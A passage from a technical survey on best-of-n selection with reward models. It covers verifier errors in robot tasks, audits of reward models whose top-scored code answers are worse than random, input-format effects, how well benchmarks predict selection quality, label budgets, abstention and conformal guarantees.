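
| Error in the verifier | Highest score | Soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% |
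| Object positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% |

Each result comes from 600 runs, so a 4-point difference in safe completion is only about one and a half standard errors. No single setting was best on both measures under every error. Under the two arm errors, soft selection had a higher rate of safe completion than picking the top score with the accurate verifier. If this difference is not due to chance, soft selection did more than correct for the simulator's errors. Even the accurate verifier looks only five control steps ahead, so its score is still a proxy for finishing the task safely.

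The second remedy changed the weights on safety and progress, fitting them to scores from the accurate simulator. In the group of tasks near people, with the arm simulated as too strong, 43 of 50 runs ended in safe completion, compared with 34 for soft selection with the original weights. Across all the tasks used for evaluation, the results were mixed:

| Error in the verifier | Safe completion | Violations |
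|---|---|---|
| Arm too strong | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |
| Arm too weak | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Object positions | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |

For the two arm errors, the researchers fitted the weights on only three tasks, which may be too few to represent the other 57. The fitting also changed how strongly selection favoured high scores, so the results do not isolate the effect of the weights. For errors in object positions, they fitted and tested the weights on the same 60 tasks, and violations still increased. The fitted weight on safety was zero, probably because a simulator that misplaces objects by 10 cm poorly predicts which movements will touch them.

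## Testing a reward model before using it in a new domain

Someone has to judge a sample of the top-scored answers in a new domain, because the reward model's scores alone cannot show whether those answers are good.

A useful test measures the true quality of the answers that selection would return. It therefore needs prompts from the new domain, and the same base policy and input format that will be used in deployment. A test on randomly drawn answers mostly measures answers that would not be selected, because few of them score high enough.

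### An audit of the top-scored answers

Gui and colleagues use the calibration curve to audit reward models. They ran the audit on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that Frick, Li and colleagues introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). PPE covers mathematics (MATH), science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), Python programming (MBPP+) and instruction following (IFEval), with about 500 prompts for each. Each prompt has 32 responses from one of four language models, and automatic checks label each response right or wrong.

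The audit has six steps:

1. Draw 32 answers to each prompt, label them, and score them with the reward model.
2. Divide the prompts into two halves.
3. On one half, compare the accuracy of each prompt's four top-scored answers with the accuracy of all 32, and average the differences.
4. If the average difference is negative, find which n from 1 to 32 gives the highest accuracy on that half, and use it as a cap. Otherwise keep n = 32.
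5. On the other half, compare the accuracy of the chosen n with that of n = 32.
6. Swap the halves and repeat.

Let $c_{i,(j)}$ be 1 if the answer to prompt $i$ ranked $j$ from the bottom is right, and 0 if it is wrong. With $P$ prompts, the quantity in step 3 is

$$E = \frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\left(\frac14\sum_{j=29}^{32} c_{i,(j)} - \frac1{32}\sum_{j=1}^{32} c_{i,(j)}\right).$$

If half of a prompt's 32 answers are right but only one of its top four is, that prompt contributes 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25.

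Checking the cap on the second half of the prompts, which were not used to choose it, removes a selection bias. Picking the best of several measured accuracies favours those inflated by chance, just as best-of-n favours responses with inflated scores.

### Harmful top scores in code generation

Gui and colleagues audited 13 reward models on each of the five tasks, for a total of 65 pairings. The top four answers were worse than average in six pairings, all of them on MBPP+. The last column of the table shows how much the cap raised accuracy compared with n = 32 on prompts that were not used to choose the cap.

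| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Top four minus average | Best n | Gain from cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 3.9 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

After a correction for the number of tests, the gains for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B were no longer statistically clear.

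A best n of 1 means that a random answer beat any use of the reward model. This happened to the four reward models that ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly, as expected, since a second sample helps only if right answers usually outscore wrong ones. If answers to a prompt are right with probability $p$, and a right answer outscores a wrong one with probability $A$, the second sample changes accuracy by

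$$V(2) - V(1) = p(1-p)(2A-1).$$

Gui and colleagues also asked what could have predicted these failures. Swapping the halves gave 130 separate tests, and the chosen cap clearly helped in nine of them. The error among the top four answers predicted which nine with an AUROC of 0.983. Ordinary rank accuracy did nearly as well, at 0.972, and the difference could be due to chance. The spread of the top scores, which needs no labels, did worse than guessing, at 0.355.

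Rank accuracy did well because the reward models with harmful top scores also ranked ordinary pairs badly. A defect confined to the top 1% would barely affect rank accuracy, and 32 candidates per prompt are too few to reveal such a defect. These results support rank accuracy as a quick first check for small n, but do not show that it is enough for large n.

Over all 65 pairings, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 points. Soft best-of-n, with its temperature tuned on the same labels, raised it by 0.7 points. In the six harmful pairings, both methods raised accuracy by about 9 points, so having labels mattered more than the choice of method.

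The wrong programs with top scores were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and slightly more likely to be valid Python and to define the requested function. They also included explanatory text around the code more often. Gui and colleagues do not claim that these features caused the high scores.

The result also depended on which language model wrote the code. The four answers that Eurus-7B ranked highest were 13.0 points better than average when Llama-3-8B had written them, but 12.7 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku had. The effect also changed sign between language models in the other five harmful pairings. An audit of one base policy may therefore be a poor guide to another, even on the same task.

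A reward model that does well on one task can do poorly on another. Frick and colleagues report that InternLM2-7B ranked 73% of pairs correctly on MATH, the second-best result among the trained reward models, but only 44% on MBPP+.

Six failures in 65 pairings is not a reliable estimate of how common the problem is today. PPE dates from October 2024, so its reward models and language models are at least two years old. Frick and colleagues had already reported that many reward models over-optimised on MBPP+, so the audit's result on the same data is not independent confirmation. Frick and colleagues also removed most prompts that a language model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, including the hard prompts, where a large n can help most. PPE does not record which tasks resemble each reward model's training data, so the audit found differences between tasks but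 cannot show whether domain shift caused them.

### The same answers in a different format

Changing the input format can also make the top scores unreliable. Gui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems, then scored each answer in several formats with a reward model from the Tulu 3 project.

| What the reward model received | Pairs ranked correctly | Top 1% minus average | Best n |
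|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 points | 64 |
| Answer alone, as the user's message | 58.1% | −3.1 | 4 |
| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 69.8% | +4.9 | 96 |
| A different question and answer | 61.3% | +2.3 | 16 |

In the answer-only format, accuracy fell by 6.0 points between n = 4 and n = 256. In the other three formats, accuracy fell by at most 1 point after its peak, which could have been chance, so the best values of n for those formats are imprecise.

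The missing question alone cannot explain the failure, because the reward model did well when a placeholder replaced the question. The answer-only format also put the answer where the user's message normally goes, which may be the main cause. But three Skywork reward models showed no clear fall in performance when given only the answer, and none of the four models showed one on GSM8K.

A formatting mistake can look like a failure to generalise but is far easier to fix, so developers should check the input format before concluding that a reward model does not work in the new domain.

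### What benchmark scores predict

Benchmarks give some guidance on which reward model to test. Malik and colleagues compared the scores of 113 reward models on RewardBench 2 with how well the models chose among 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average accuracy of the chosen responses. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher benchmark scores gave larger best-of-n gains on code and mathematics.

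The correlation of 0.87 partly reflects how much the reward models differed in quality. Among the 17 models for which Malik and colleagues list separate results, the correlation is 0.92, but it falls to 0.66 without three weak models, including some trained on reversed preferences. A benchmark can separate good reward models from broken ones and still be a poor guide to choosing among the good ones.

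One of the weak models, which scored 42.0 on RewardBench 2, reached 49.8% with best-of-16, slightly more than the 49.2% reached by a model that scored 65.6. The higher-scoring model was trained only on the Skywork preference data, which mainly improve scores on the safety and on-topic parts of RewardBench 2. The best-of-16 tests did not measure those skills directly, so the overall benchmark score probably overstated the model's usefulness on those tests.

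Malik and colleagues also used only one base policy, a fairly weak one. They tried stronger language models, but so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. The correlation may therefore not hold for a strong base policy on hard prompts.

PPE's best-known correlations are for reward models used in training, not in best-of-n sampling. Frick and colleagues trained a language model with each of nine reward models and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. The reward models' average accuracy on PPE's human preference data had a correlation of 0.77 with how well the trained models did. The correlation was 0.80 when they used accuracy in each reward model's weaker categories instead. This suggests that a reward model's weak areas matter more than its average, at least for training.

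Benchmarks have predicted best-of-n performance less well in less familiar domains. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users. Reward models' scores on it had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with their best-of-n performance, and two older datasets reached 0.09. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that benchmark accuracy did not predict best-of-n gains in image captioning and question answering, and that the gains depended on the pool of candidates.

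A benchmark from the right domain can still compare responses that differ from those a reward model ranks in best-of-n sampling. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on counselling dialogues and found weaknesses that general benchmarks had missed. Three licensed practitioners checked 200 of the comparisons and chose the intended response in 86%, 92% and 94% of them. But the better response always came from the original counselling case and the worse one from a language model told to include subtle flaws, whereas in best-of-n all the candidates come from the same base policy and their flaws are not deliberate.

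Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates what a correlation can guarantee when someone uses it to pick the best of $K$ options. In the worst case it guarantees nothing unless

$$1 - r^2 < \frac{2.92}{K}.$$

For 113 reward models, $r$ would have to exceed 0.987, because one exception hardly affects a correlation across so many models. Suppose a benchmark perfectly predicts the performance of 112 evenly spread reward models but gives its highest score to a 113th, which performs worst. The correlation is still about 0.95, even though picking the top-scoring reward model would mean picking the worst one.

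This is a worst case and doesn't show how often such exceptions occur. On the PPE data, Viola found that the share of pairs a reward model ranked correctly was a good predictor of how much accuracy best-of-32 lost compared with perfect selection (rank correlation 0.86). Like Gui and colleagues' results, this supports measuring rank accuracy, provided it is measured on the prompts and base policy that will be used.

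### How many labels the top 1% requires

Scoring answers costs little compared with having experts judge them, so a developer should score many and label only the most informative. To estimate an accuracy $a$ to within a margin $e$ with 95% confidence takes about

$$m = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{e^2}$$

independent labels. The table uses $a = 0.5$, which needs the most.

| Margin | Labels within the top 1% | Labels if answers are picked at random |
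|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 96 | 9,600 |
| 5 points | 384 | 38,400 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | 240,100 |

The values in the last column are 100 times larger because only one random answer in 100 falls in the top 1%. To avoid labelling the other 99, a developer can draw 100 answers to each of 96 prompts, score all 9,600, and label only the top-scored answer to each. This directly measures the accuracy of best-of-100.

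To find out whether selection helps, the developer also needs to label one random answer to each prompt. Estimating the difference in accuracy between selected and random answers to within 10 percentage points takes about 192 prompts, or 384 labels, if the two labels for a prompt are unrelated. It usually takes fewer, because both answers tend to be wrong on very hard prompts and right on very easy ones.

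Choosing n requires labels at several values of n, but the same answer often has the highest score at more than one. Suppose the developer draws 64 answers to each prompt and finds the top-scored one among the first 1, 4, 16 and 64. Each fourfold increase changes the top-scored answer three times in four, so a prompt needs 3.25 labels on average. For 200 prompts, that is about 650 labels, compared with 12,800 for labelling every answer. The accuracy at each n then has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is small enough to detect the large losses in the MBPP+ results but too large to identify the best n when nearby values give similar accuracy.

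Testing for rare but serious failures requires larger samples. If 299 randomly chosen best-of-n outputs contain no dangerous answer, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are dangerous. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires 2,995 outputs with no dangerous answer.

### Why a pool cannot certify a larger n

With 32 answers per prompt, a developer can measure best-of-n only up to n = 32. Even if the curve is still rising at that point, a rare defect could make it fall at larger n.

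Suppose a reward model always gives its top score to a kind of wrong answer that makes up one in 10,000 samples. A PPE-sized pool of 512 prompts with 32 answers each contains about 1.6 such answers on average. They lower the accuracy of best-of-32 by at most about 0.3 percentage points, which is too little to notice. But best-of-n would select such an answer on 9.5% of prompts at n = 1,000 and 63% at n = 10,000.

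Testing more prompts could reveal this defect but would still miss an even rarer one. A developer who plans to use n = 256 therefore has to sample 256 answers per prompt in the test, although most of them don't need labels.

### Options when labels are few

**Keeping n small** limits the damage from rare, overrated answers and requires no labels, but it can still lower accuracy. By the formula above, a reward model with Starling-7B's rank accuracy would lower answer accuracy by 5.7 points when n goes from one to two on a prompt where half the answers are right.

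A few hundred labels can be enough to detect a reward model that ranks answers worse than chance. With 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, a measured rank accuracy of 38.7% has a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 48%, which excludes the 50% expected from chance. If half of all answers are right, about half of randomly drawn pairs will have one right and one wrong answer, so finding 100 such pairs takes about 200 random pairs, or 400 labels.

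**Abstention** means giving no answer when the best candidate is too likely to be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule in which a correct answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong one loses $\tau$, and abstaining earns 0. An answer that is correct with probability $p$ earns $p - \tau$ on average, so it is worth giving only if $p > \tau$. With $\tau = 0.85$, a system whose selected answers are right 66.6% of the time would lose an average of 0.18 points per prompt by answering everything, so it should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 85%.

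Finding those prompts is hard because reward-model scores may not be comparable between prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tests this by selecting the highest-scored responses across all prompts and measuring their quality with separate labels. On HelpSteer, a dataset of quality-rated responses, the reward model that was most accurate within prompts selected worse responses than a model trained to match each prompt's average rating.

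Subtracting each prompt's average score does not reliably solve the problem. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests, it lowered the helpfulness of the selected responses for all six open reward models and both closed judges. The differences in score between prompts on HelpSteer evidently contained useful information, unlike the misleading differences between languages described earlier. Labels from the new domain are needed to tell whether its score differences are useful or misleading.

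**Human review** of the selected answers requires one judgement per prompt for as long as the system is in use. If 30% of selected answers are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of those and accept every right answer, about 8% of the accepted answers are still wrong. Reviewers might catch fewer if the errors are as polished as the top-scored programs on MBPP+. Their judgements also show how accurate selection is at the n in use. To learn whether selection beats picking a candidate at random, reviewers would also have to judge some random candidates, without knowing which ones the reward model chose.

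Retraining can correct the reward model itself, but the result depends on the training data and the base language model. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, those trained on the Tulu preference data scored 75.4% on factual accuracy and 76.2% on recognising on-topic answers. Those trained on the Skywork data scored 62.5% and 92.3%, respectively. On mathematics, their best reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 71.6%, compared with 69.9% for one based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A language model that is already strong in the new domain may therefore be a better base than a larger one.

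A developer with few labels can also keep most of the reward model fixed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trains only a final scoring layer, in batches of 50 comparisons chosen to be informative, and tests the result with best-of-8 sampling. The test prompts resemble the training prompts, and two other reward models act as judges, so the results do not show how many human labels a new domain would need. Retraining changes which answers get the top scores, so the developer has to repeat the audit with labels not used in training.

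### Conformal guarantees and exchangeability

Conformal methods use labelled examples to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee that holds even if the scorer is poor. *Conformal Alignment* (2024) applies them to language-model outputs. It trains a simple predictor on labelled examples to estimate how trustworthy each new output is, then accepts a set of outputs in which the expected share of untrustworthy ones stays below a chosen level.

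The method compares each new output with a separate calibration set of labelled outputs. If $b$ untrustworthy outputs in a calibration set of size $m$ have a predicted score at least as high as the new one, the new output gets the value

$$\frac{1+b}{m+1}.$$

With 999 calibration outputs and $b = 20$, the value is 0.021. A small value means few bad outputs scored this high. To keep the expected share of bad outputs at or below 10% in a batch of 100, the method accepts the 30 outputs with the smallest values if all 30 are at most 0.03. In general, it accepts the $k$ outputs with the smallest values, where $k$ is the largest number for which those values are all at most $0.1 \times k/100$.

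The guarantee holds for any predictor, but with a poor one the method accepts few or no outputs. A very small calibration set has the same effect, because no value can be below $1/(m+1)$. With 19 calibration outputs, the smallest possible value is 0.05, so the method could accept outputs from this batch only if at least 50 of them qualified together.

The main assumption is that the calibration outputs and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Outputs labelled in a familiar domain are not exchangeable with outputs from a new one. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), which sets a threshold for when a model should decline to answer, states that its guarantee does not extend to data from other sources.

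Selection can break exchangeability even within one domain. For example, randomly sampled calibration answers are not exchangeable with the best-of-64 answers that users receive. Running the same best-of-64 procedure on every calibration prompt and labelling the selected answers restores exchangeability, provided the calibration prompts are exchangeable with users' prompts.

*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) shows that reporting results only for some prompts, such as those with high scores, also breaks exchangeability. It restores exchangeability by using only the calibration examples that remain comparable with the chosen case. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a similar guarantee for chosen cases if the rule for choosing them does not depend on the order of the data.

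Even a valid guarantee holds only on average across accepted answers. If 90% of them are right, accuracy could be 95% on six-sevenths of them and 60% on the rest. The guarantee also stops applying if the prompts, the base policy, the reward model or n changes after calibration. Conformal methods therefore still need labels from the new domain, which they use to set an explicit limit on the error rate.
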